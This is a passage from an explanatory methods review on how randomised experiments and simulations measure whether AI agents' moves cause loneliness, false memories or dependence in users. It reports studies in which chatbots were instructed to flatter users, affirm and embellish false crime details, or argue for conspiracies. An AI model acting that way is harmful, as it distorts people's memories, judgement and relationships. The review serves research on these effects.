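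In a placebo test, the investigator makes a change that should have no effect and checks that it has none. This matters because language models can react to trivial details. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, recounts an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. Yan and colleagues added neutral paragraphs to their users' profiles and found changes of only 0.4 and 0.6 points. Li and Ji paraphrased some of the climate messages and also reversed their arguments, which should have made a large difference. For one message, the paraphrase changed the estimated effect on climate action by 0.4 points and the reversal by only 1.3. In a replay, the investigator would paraphrase the agent's original move and check that the simulated tenant's state stays the same. None of these studies has run such a test with distress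 or dependence as the outcome.

Another placebo test uses questions whose answers the agent's move can't change. Lin and colleagues call the answers negative control outcomes, and found shifts in them across several major model families. The investigator could ask the simulated tenant, in a copy of each branch, whether the sister visited last year. If the tenant says yes in 70% of continuations without the remark and 45% with it, the remark has changed the past that the model gives the tenant. With 20 continuations per branch, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 12 points, so the investigator should first compare two batches that received the same move.

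The most informative check is calibration, or simulating an experiment whose result in people is already known. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison covering 70 American survey studies, in which the effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones but were systematically too large. An investigator can use such a simulator to rank moves by their effects, and can correct the size of those effects. If the simulated effects averaged twice the human ones in similar experiments, the 12-point rise in dependence would be corrected to 6 points. The correction is less reliable when the experiments are less similar to the case being investigated, since Li and Ji found that errors varied with the outcome and the country.

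Researchers have made such comparisons for climate messages, grocery prices and job negotiations, but none of these studies calibrated a replay against changes in people's distress or dependence. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which gave people warmer or colder agents, could serve as a benchmark. Calibration is harder for the cases that matter most. Yan and colleagues paired distressed simulated users with an assistant instructed not to direct them to help. They used simulation because they could not have done this with distressed people. No human trial can calibrate their result for the same reason, so an investigator would have to extrapolate from milder moves and less vulnerable people.

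## Randomised experiments within a single conversation

The most direct way to learn how people respond to an agent's moves is to randomise those moves in conversations with people. Unlike a simulated user, a person can't go through both versions of the same conversation, so each version needs its own group.

### Two phases and a join

The design that best fits the tenant's case splits the conversation into two phases. In the first, a coin toss decides whether each tenant gets an agent that probes and sympathises or one that discusses only the letter. In the second, every tenant gets the same agent, which asks the same questions in the same order, such as how they have been managing since the move and whom they could ring this week. Tenants privately rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 before the chat, between the phases, and at the end.

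The shared second phase gives the plain agent's users a chance to mention their loneliness, which they never get in most transcripts. The table shows invented results for two cases. In each cell, the first figure is for tenants who started with the probing agent and the second is for those who started with the plain one.

| | The agent only drew loneliness out | The agent produced loneliness |
|---|---|---|
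| Mentioned loneliness in the first phase | 60% and 10% | 60% and 10% |
| Average rating at the join | 5.0 and 5.0 | 6.5 and 5.0 |
| Mentioned loneliness by the end | 65% and 60% | 80% and 60% |

An ordinary log would contain only the first row, which is the same in both cases. The ratings at the join differ only if the agent changed how tenants felt. By the end, the plain agent's tenants have nearly caught up in the first case, because someone has now asked them. The last row is weaker evidence than the ratings, because trust built up in the first phase may make tenants more talkative in the second. It may even make them more candid in a questionnaire.

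The rating at the end shows whether an effect lasts. If the groups differ by 1.5 points at the join and 0.2 at the end, the probing lowered the tenants' mood for a few minutes. A gap that first appears at the end could mean that an early remark took time to affect them. For example, a tenant who has heard that their sister pulled away for good may feel worse only when the agent asks whom they could ring.

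Keeping the second phase identical is difficult. An agent that sends everyone the same words will sometimes ignore what the tenant has just written. An agent that follows the same policy for everyone sounds more natural, but it will send lonelier tenants different messages, so part of any difference at the end will have come through those messages. Either agent should start without the first transcript, so that it doesn't continue in the first agent's style.

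*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly this structure. Participants spent five minutes discussing a topic with a chatbot whose attitude depended on their assigned group. Everyone then discussed the same topic with a confederate, a person working for the researchers. Using a human partner makes the second phase more realistic but less uniform, since the confederate may react to a participant's mood or learn which chatbot the participant talked to.

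Randomisation already makes the groups alike on average, so the main benefit of a rating before the chat is precision. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes 0.7² = 49% of the variance in the second, and the experiment needs only about half as many people. The first rating also shows who was affected. If tenants who started at 2 hardly change and those who started at 6 rise by two points, the agent amplified loneliness that was already there. If people drop out, the investigator can check whether those who left were lonelier to begin with.

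### False memories

The clearest experiments on suggestibility concern memory, because the researchers know what participants saw. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One group answered on a survey form, another in a chat with a scripted chatbot, and the third in a chat with a language model instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When a participant accepted that there was a car, the language model confirmed the detail, elaborated on it and praised their attention. The fourth group,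 the control, was not asked these questions. All four groups then answered the same follow-up questions, and did so again a week later.

| Group | False details accepted straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are average shares of the five false details, so 36.4% means 1.82 details per person. The control group accepted some false details without a misleading interview, so the effect of the whole interview is the difference between the last row and the first, which was 25.6 points immediately and 16.4 a week later. Chan and colleagues stress that false memories in the language-model group stayed constant over the week. But the control group's nearly doubled, so the interview's effect shrank by about a third. The follow-up questions may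 themselves have suggested the false details to the control group.

The two chatbot groups received the same questions, so the 9.6-point difference between them comes from the feedback. That difference was statistically significant, while the one between the scripted chatbot and the survey was not. Agreement seems to have mattered more than the chat format. Because the chatbot agreed with whatever people answered, it mainly reinforced mistakes people had already made, the kind of amplification suspected in the tenant's case. The feedback combined agreement, invented detail and praise, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

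None of the groups talked to a chatbot that told the truth. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) added that comparison. Its 180 participants read an article and then either did nothing further, read an honest or a misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot mixed false points with true ones. People who had talked to it recalled significantly more false points than the other groups.

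In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who chatted with a misleading chatbot formed more false memories. They also recalled the fewest true points and were less confident about them than people in the honest groups. A misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, and with 36 people in each group that difference could be due to chance. Discussing a falsehood therefore seems more likely to create a false memory than reading it. However, participants were tested straight after the chat, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting, which few had a personal stake in. A tenant talking to an AI agent about a sister they have known for decades may be harder to mislead, or easier if the agent's remark confirms a fear.

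Both experiments measure how many falsehoods people absorbed. To show that an agent made someone more suggestible, researchers would need a different source to introduce new false details in the second phase.

### Sycophancy, conviction and reliance

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), the sycophancy study that Tappin criticises, reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the two that used written scenarios, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

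After the live chat, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who used the non-sycophantic version (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends (0.22 to 0.75) and 0.61 points more inclined to use the same AI again for similar questions (0.33 to 0.88). They also trusted it more. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

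The effects on feeling right were larger in the written scenarios, at 2.07 and 1.55 points. One reason may be that people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imagined ones. Another is that everyone in a scenario group read the same kind of reply, while people in a live chat could argue with the agent and change what it wrote next.

The word "dependence" in the paper's title needs caution because it is based on participants' trust in the AI and their stated willingness to use it again, measured minutes after a single conversation. The experiment provides stronger evidence about participants' conviction than about their dependence.

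Even there, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the other version's criticism, because participants rated themselves only after the chat. Suppose their average rating beforehand would have been 4.5. Final averages of 5.2 with the flattering version and 4.2 with the critical one would mean the flattery caused most of the difference, while 4.6 and 3.6 would mean the criticism did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. A rating before the chat would have helped, although writing about a quarrel may change how people see it even if nobody answers.

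One of the loneliness experiments that Tappin discusses controls for the effect of writing by comparing GPT-4 with a journaling exercise. Both groups put their thoughts into words, and loneliness fell more in the group that got replies. Experiments like this test whether an agent relieves a painful state, and they are poor evidence about whether it can cause one because relief and harm probably come from different moves.

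### Randomising turn by turn

A two-phase experiment compares whole openings. To study a single move, such as the remark about the sister, Fresh and Shin suggest randomising the agent's next message at chosen points in a conversation. The investigator sets a rule, for example that a turn is eligible when the tenant has just mentioned a relative. At each eligible turn, a coin toss decides whether the agent speculates about the relative or says that it can't know. With Qₜ = 1 marking an eligible turn, the experiment estimates

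E[Y(Hₜ, a) − Y(Hₜ, a′) | Qₜ = 1]

This is the message effect at the turns where the investigator intervened, and it may differ at other turns. Even with the coin toss, a tenant's temperament can still influence whether they mention a relative, so the result describes tenants who mention one.

Health researchers have developed a version of this for phone apps, called the micro-randomised trial. The app randomises each participant again at every decision point, often hundreds of times (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*). One such trial, HeartSteps, randomised whether inactive people got a suggestion to take a short walk. Researchers have started to use the design with language models too. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that reassigned participants each day to one of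 five ways of generating a motivational message. A single chat has far fewer decision points than these trials, so an experiment within a chat would have to pool data from many users.

The quantity that these trials estimate is called a causal excursion effect. Let Aₜ be 1 if the agent sends the message under study at point *t*, such as a probing question, and 0 if it sends the neutral alternative. Āₜ₋₁ stands for all the earlier random assignments, and Iₜ = 1 means that it was acceptable to randomise at that point. For an outcome measured right after the message, the effect is

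E[Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1]

The effect at point *t* is the average difference in outcome between two versions of the conversation. Both follow the trial's random schedule up to *t*, then depart from it once, one with a probing question and the other with a neutral message. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) instead uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If 30% of tenants write something lonely after a probing question and 20% after a neutral message, the effect is log(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41.

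Loneliness may take a few turns to appear. For an outcome measured three messages later, Lin and Qian compare one probing question followed by two neutral messages with three neutral messages in a row. The analyst uses only the decision points where chance produced one of these sequences. If a fair coin flip decides each message, that is a quarter of the decision points, and each gets a weight of four. Each message added to the window then halves the number of usable decision points.

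Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines a version of the causal excursion effect for outcomes measured at the end. It lets the random schedule continue after the departure from it, and it includes indirect effects. If a clumsy question makes a tenant leave the conversation, for example, the question's effect includes the effect of missing the later messages. When Qian applied this to HeartSteps, suggestions sent early in the study had a larger effect on participants' habits at the end than later ones did, even though more time had passed. By analogy, an investigator shouldn't assume that the last alarming message before a crisis mattered most.

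All these effects are relative to the trial's own message schedule. In one of Qian's examples, messages weaken each other when they come in succession. Suppose, on this pattern, that a probing question adds 1 point to a tenant's final loneliness, but that two in a row add 0.4 points less than they would separately. If the trial sends a probing question with probability *p* at each turn, one in the middle of the chat has an effect of

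1 − (0.4 + 0.4)*p*

The effect is 0.92 points in a trial where the agent rarely probes (*p* = 0.1) and 0.28 in one where it nearly always does (*p* = 0.9), although the tenants and the questions are the same. The single effects also don't add up to the effect of the whole evening. Replacing six neutral messages with six probing questions would add 6 − 5 × 0.4 = 4 points, but the six separate effects sum to 5.6 in the first trial and 2.4 in the second. If alarming remarks reinforce each other, the errors are reversed, and a trial with few such remarks would underestimate the effect of an agent that makes them constantly.

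Immediate and delayed outcomes can differ. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) followed 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the system randomly chose one of four review activities, a median of seven times per student. Students rated the review's usefulness at 4.61 out of 7 when they reflected on the session as a whole without AI feedback, and 1.29 points higher (0.29 to 2.29) when they got AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said. After the higher-rated activity, however, students made less use of strong questions, one of the skills the course taught, in their next session.

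That drop may be due to chance, since the researchers compared each of three activities with the first on four skills, and one "significant" result in twelve comparisons is not surprising. Students also rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and those who skipped the rating may have found the review less useful. The trial randomised what happened after each conversation, so it illustrates the method but does not test an agent's moves during a conversation.

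### Confounds that survive randomisation

Participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. After eight rounds with an AI that insists they were right, participants can easily guess the expected answer when asked whether they were right. Chan and colleagues disguised the purpose of their study by telling participants it was about viewing video coverage of a crime. But participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and some may have deferred to it by repeating a detail it had confirmed. At least on the first day, their answers would look the same as those of people whose memory had changed.

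Users can also steer the agent away from its assigned style, as the therapist does in the example from Fresh and Shin. The investigator has to keep everyone in their assigned group and report how often the agent kept to its assigned style. Dropping the conversations in which the agent strayed would remove the calm users from the uncivil group and nobody from the civil one.

Chat length causes a similar problem. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment that varied only what participants read beforehand, and the chatbot had no information about which group they were in. Participants who had read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them still exchanged more messages with it. If an analyst compared only chats of equal length, the groups would no longer contain the same kinds of people. In one conversation, the chatbot also revealed its assigned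 strategy.

People who leave early can hide harm. Suppose the probing agent has no effect on loneliness, and that in each group of 100 tenants, half would score 7 at the end and half 3, an average of 5. If the probing agent's questions drive 20 of the lonelier tenants to close the app, the remaining 80 average (30 × 7 + 50 × 3)/80 = 4.5. The agent then seems to have reduced loneliness by half a point, although it has only driven lonely people away. An investigator can limit this bias by paying people to answer the final questions even if they leave the chat, and by reporting departures as an outcome.

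The states in these experiments are also mild. In their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts, such as excluding someone or making them uncomfortable. They turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits because participants had to have experienced something very similar to one of four scenarios. The *Science* article concludes that almost anyone can be susceptible, since personality and demographics made little difference. But an experiment on minor quarrels can't show how a flattering agent affects someone who is delusional or suicidal. The effect could be many times larger, or the agent could add little to the effects of the illness.

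### Ethical limits on inducing distress

Researchers can't ethically expose isolated people to the agent behaviour they fear is harming them. Micro-randomised trials build such limits into their design. Qian and colleagues give the example of an app that never sends a prompt while someone is driving, and the analysis leaves those moments out. A trial with tenants might likewise stop randomising once someone mentions hopelessness. That would protect the tenant, but the trial would then provide no estimate of the agent's effect on the people an investigator most needs to know about.

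Researchers can partly avoid this problem by inducing only mild states, which are more acceptable when they can be reversed afterwards. Cheng and colleagues told all their participants which version they had talked to, and that its stance was not an actual judgement of them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that it might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Finally, they rated their belief again so the researchers could check whether the correction had worked. Distress is harder to reverse than a belief, because learning that an unkind remark was assigned at random doesn't undo the time someone spent upset. Correction also conflicts with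 follow-up, because researchers who want to measure false memories after a week have to leave them uncorrected until then.

Stopping rules limit how far a user's state can develop, so they can conceal an effect in a randomised experiment. The coaching chatbot in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) asks users to rate their stress from 0 to 5 at the end of some sessions, and starts a short helping exercise if the rating is above 2. With a rule like this, if the probing agent pushes more tenants over the threshold, more of them get the exercise, and the groups may look alike by the end. The investigator should therefore compare the ratings that the rule uses and count how often each group triggers it.

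The third way is to randomise a protective move instead of a harmful one. In the experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made small talk with all participants and then told them something false about health or nutrition. After more small talk, everyone got a correction. Only its source varied, chosen at random from the chatbot itself, an expert chatbot or a web page.

An agent that already serves distressed users could test protective moves without making anyone worse off than usual. When a tenant writes "I've got nobody else", researchers could randomise whether the agent answers as it normally would or also encourages them to ring their sister. If the encouragement leaves tenants a point less lonely, then the usual reply leaves them a point lonelier than they needed to be. That is a causal claim about the agent's own behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent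 made them lonely to begin with. The experiment is defensible only while nobody knows whether the encouragement helps, since withholding a reply known to help would be harmful.

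## Randomised trials lasting weeks

An experiment within one conversation can show that a remark upset someone, but dependence on an agent probably takes repeated contact to develop. A trial lasting weeks allows time for that, and for effects on the rest of the user's life to appear, such as no longer ringing friends.

Such a trial can't link the outcome to any particular move. Suppose researchers randomly give tenants a warm or a cold agent for a month, and each tenant has twenty conversations with ten agent messages in each. If tenants with the warm agent end up more dependent, the cause could be any of the agent's 200 moves, or the way they built on each other. The trial estimates a policy effect, so it can show that the warm style made tenants more dependent on average, but not whether the remark about the sister contributed.

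### Warmth in five strengths

Kirk and colleagues controlled the agent's style with a steering vector. A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which a program adds to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

new activations = old activations + λ*v*

Here *v* is the vector and λ sets its strength. Kirk and colleagues trained *v* on pairs of replies so that adding it made a relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made a relationship-avoiding one more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the agent is formal and impersonal, while at 1 it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows interest in the relationship.

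Steering is harder for users to undo than written instructions. In tests where a simulated user asked the agent to change its manner halfway through, the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions moved by about 4. But steering for warmth also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may be due to sycophancy.

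In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their agent for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomised the strength of the vector, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the agent received summaries of earlier conversations. Participants rated their attachment every Friday on scales from 0 to 100. In a second trial, they randomised the same three things for 1,506 other people, who had a single session and answered more questions after a month without the agent.

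Separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended, was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking agents (strengths above 0) than with relationship-avoiding ones (strengths below 0). The topic also mattered, for some outcomes more than the agent's manner did.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
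| Feeling understood by the agent | +10.3 points | +3.5 points |
| Reliance | +2.7 points | +8.6 points |
| Comfort in disclosing | +2.5 points | +6.7 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.06 standard deviations |

The gap in reliance between the topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in disclosure from 4.2 to 9.3. Part of this may come from the questions participants were asked, since someone who has spent a month debating policy has less reason to wish they could discuss their problems with the agent between sessions. Still, the result matters for chat logs, where users choose their own topics. A lonely user who talks about loneliness may come to rely on an agent more than a user who asks about tax, even if the agent has the same manner with both.

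Memory made little difference to attachment, although people noticed whether their agent had it. Relationship-seeking agents seemed personalised even without memory, which may partly explain why memory added so little.

The trial found no lasting benefit or harm from relationship-seeking agents compared with cold ones. The difference in emotional health was zero (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Within each conversation, relationship-seeking agents left people feeling about 2.5 points more positive, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also found these agents 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so an experiment that stopped after one conversation would have measured their appeal only at its highest.

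People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics had improved by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed emotions had hardly changed (0.01). Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. But they did not assign people to the two trials at random, so the comparison with the single-session group is weaker than comparisons within each trial.

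The same weakness affects the evidence that attachment needs repeated contact. After a month of conversations, people with relationship-seeking agents were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with relationship-avoiding ones. After a single session, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. But the month-long participants answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session participants answered a month after their only one, so the contrast may partly reflect how recent the contact was. The goodbye task avoids this problem because both groups did it straight after talking to the agent. The odds of staying to say goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session.

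### More warmth, then less attachment

Attachment did not rise steadily with the strength of the vector. It peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the agent's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

attachment = *a* + *b*λ + *c*λ² + *d*λ³

and found a positive *b* with negative *c* and *d*, which produces a rise followed by a fall. They also estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a natural warmth equivalent to a strength of 0.28, not far below the peak.

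A trial with only two strengths can miss a curve like this. Suppose attachment averages 40 at a strength of 0, 46 at 0.5 and 41 at 1. Comparing 0 with 1 would show that warmth adds one point, while comparing 0 with 0.5 would show six. In the goodbye task, for example, people said goodbye most often to moderately warm agents, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so the average difference between warm and cold agents was not significant. After saying goodbye to the coldest agent, 15.8% of people felt worse about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

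A steady dose-response would be an unreliable test of whether an agent's warmth causes attachment, although investigators often take one as a sign of causation because they expect more of a cause to produce more of its effect. In chat logs, attachment can rise smoothly with warmth because users choose how much warmth they get. Finding that users don't become attached to an excessively warm agent also doesn't show that warmth is harmless.

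### A rise that every group shared

Separation distress rose in every arm of the trial, by an average of 1.92 points a week, plus 0.61 points a week for each unit of steering strength. From the first Friday to the fourth, it rose by 3 × (1.92 + 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 6.7 points for people with a moderately warm agent and 3 × (1.92 − 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 4.8 points for people with a moderately cold one. If Kirk and colleagues had given everyone the warm agent, they might have attributed the rise of nearly 7 points to its warmth, but the comparison with the cold agent shows that warmth accounts for less than 2 of those points.

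The rest came mainly in the final week. Each Friday, participants answered a question about being sad that the week's conversations were over. On the first three Fridays they faced only a weekend's break, but on the fourth they faced losing the agent altogether. The higher ratings may therefore reflect anticipation of the end, and people might have answered much the same about any daily activity they had got used to.

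A control group without an agent can't provide the missing trend, because its members have no agent to miss. Researchers could instead give the control group another daily activity and ask whether they will miss that. They could also stagger the endings, so that in the fourth week a random half of participants know they have another month. If only those about to stop become sadder, the approaching end is the cause.

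The shared rise also affects how many participants Kirk and colleagues classified as showing signs of dependency. They counted the 23% whose separation distress rose over the month while their liking for the agent fell. Some of those people would probably not have qualified if the study had continued. Comparing the arms is safer because they all ended at the same time. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking agent instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person fitted this pattern. When the agent was relationship-seeking and the topics were also emotional, there was one additional person for every 11.

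### Flattery and other relationships

A longer trial can also test whether an agent changes how people feel about their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, so it is a better comparison than the critical agent in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

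People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap between their readiness to seek advice from the AI and from people close to them was also 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. If the tenant's agent had this effect, the tenant would still see the sister but enjoy it a little less.

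Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, so the increase can't have come from the AI learning more about them. Ibrahim and colleagues also calculate that 41% of the fall in social satisfaction was mediated by a narrowing gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by other people. That figure is less secure than the fall itself, because the trial didn't randomise how understood people felt. For example, a participant who quarrelled with a friend in the second week would feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whatever the AI had written.

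### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned participants to nine groups, combining three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal and personal). They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In a March 2025 account of the trial, Phang and colleagues reported that voice was associated with better emotional wellbeing after they controlled for how long people used the chatbot. The later version of the main paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although the chatbot and its users behaved differently across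 the groups.

The two accounts may differ because of the adjustment for time. Comparing people with equal use, like comparing chats of equal length, can undo the randomisation. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and each group of 100 contains 50 lonely people, who will score 6 for loneliness at the end, and 50 sociable people, who will score 3. In the text group, only the lonely people become heavy users. Voice takes longer, so in the voice group 25 of the sociable people become heavy users too. Heavy users of text average 6, and heavy users of voice average (50 × 6 + 25 × 3)/75 = 5. Voice seems to reduce loneliness by a point among heavy users, although both full groups average 4.5.

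A null result from a trial of this size does not rule out small effects. With about 327 people per version of the chatbot, the 95% interval around a difference between two versions extends roughly 0.15 standard deviations either way before adjusting for starting scores.

The clearest pattern in the trial was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial randomised which chatbot people got but not how long they used it, so this pattern does not establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

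Heavy use could cause loneliness by taking up evenings people would have spent with friends, or by making friends seem hard work compared with a patient agent. Loneliness could also cause heavy use, since a person with nobody to see has more time to chat. Suppose lonely tenants score 7 for loneliness and use the agent for 40 minutes a day, while other tenants score 3 and use it for 5. Loneliness then appears to rise by 1.1 points for every ten minutes of daily use, even if use has no effect on loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would remove most of this apparent effect, but not the effect of later events. If a tenant's partner leaves in the second week, the tenant will probably both chat more and feel lonelier by the fourth.

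Users also choose the kind of agent they talk to. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. So in ordinary use, how much flattery a person receives depends partly on how much they want it.

Comparisons on the live service have the same difficulty. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users, including "power users" who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on a particular day. These users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. We can't tell from these differences what heavy use did to them. And because one extreme day was enough to qualify, their use would be expected to fall afterwards through regression to the mean, even if their attachment didn't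 change.

### Following the same people for a year

Panel studies survey the same people several times without assigning them anything. If use in one survey predicts loneliness in the next among people who started out equally lonely, this suggests that use comes first. Researchers can also test in the same data whether loneliness predicts later use.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato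 Chips*, Dunn says that lonely people turn to AI and that AI may make them lonelier.

Both could be true, for example if an agent worsens loneliness that was already there. But the four surveys were months apart, so events between them could have affected the results. A break-up shortly before one survey could raise chatbot use at once and loneliness more slowly, making it look as if the use had caused the loneliness. The disagreement may also arise because the broader measure is more stable and would be slower to register a temporary low.

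*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional and user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use at the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing at the second. The negative association was indirect. People who had used the service intensively at the first survey tended to use it more at the second, and higher use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. The second survey measured use, time spent with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so the data are compatible with chatbots displacing friends and also with unhappy people withdrawing from friends and chatting more.

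### Randomising use itself

Researchers have to assign chatbot use to find out what effects it has. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater influence on their dealings with others. These links are correlations, because the researchers did not assign people's desire for connection or how human they found the chatbot. With about 90 people in each group, the confidence interval around the overall effect would be wide, about 0.3 standard deviations either way before adjustment.

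Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Participants completed five surveys by the end of the two weeks and, on most other days, a short questionnaire about their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

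Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for one day (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the end, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also reported more social interactions each day, and daily questionnaires showed that this difference widened over the fortnight. That gradual growth, which surveys at only the beginning and end would not have shown, fits a change of habit better than enthusiasm on the first day. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

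Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared, so these were mostly not lonely people confiding in a machine. When participants described what had changed, some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. If AI use had been making them lonelier, it probably did so by removing reasons to talk to people, not through alarming or flattering messages from the agent. In that case, an agent could contribute to the tenant's loneliness just by drafting the letter, if the tenant would otherwise have rung the sister for help.

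The trial also provides some evidence on whether heavy use causes loneliness. If minutes of use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no relation between daily use and the fall in loneliness. People who had held an account for longer did gain more. This is only modest evidence against a simple effect of daily minutes on loneliness, because neither comparison was randomised and participants estimated their own daily use.

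Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn $5.71. Making the control group abstain for a day reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

### Dropout, outside use and updates

More people drop out of a trial the longer it lasts, and these dropouts can hide harm, as they can when people leave a single chat. Kirk and colleagues retained 91% of the participants who had at least one conversation, with no difference between arms. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished.

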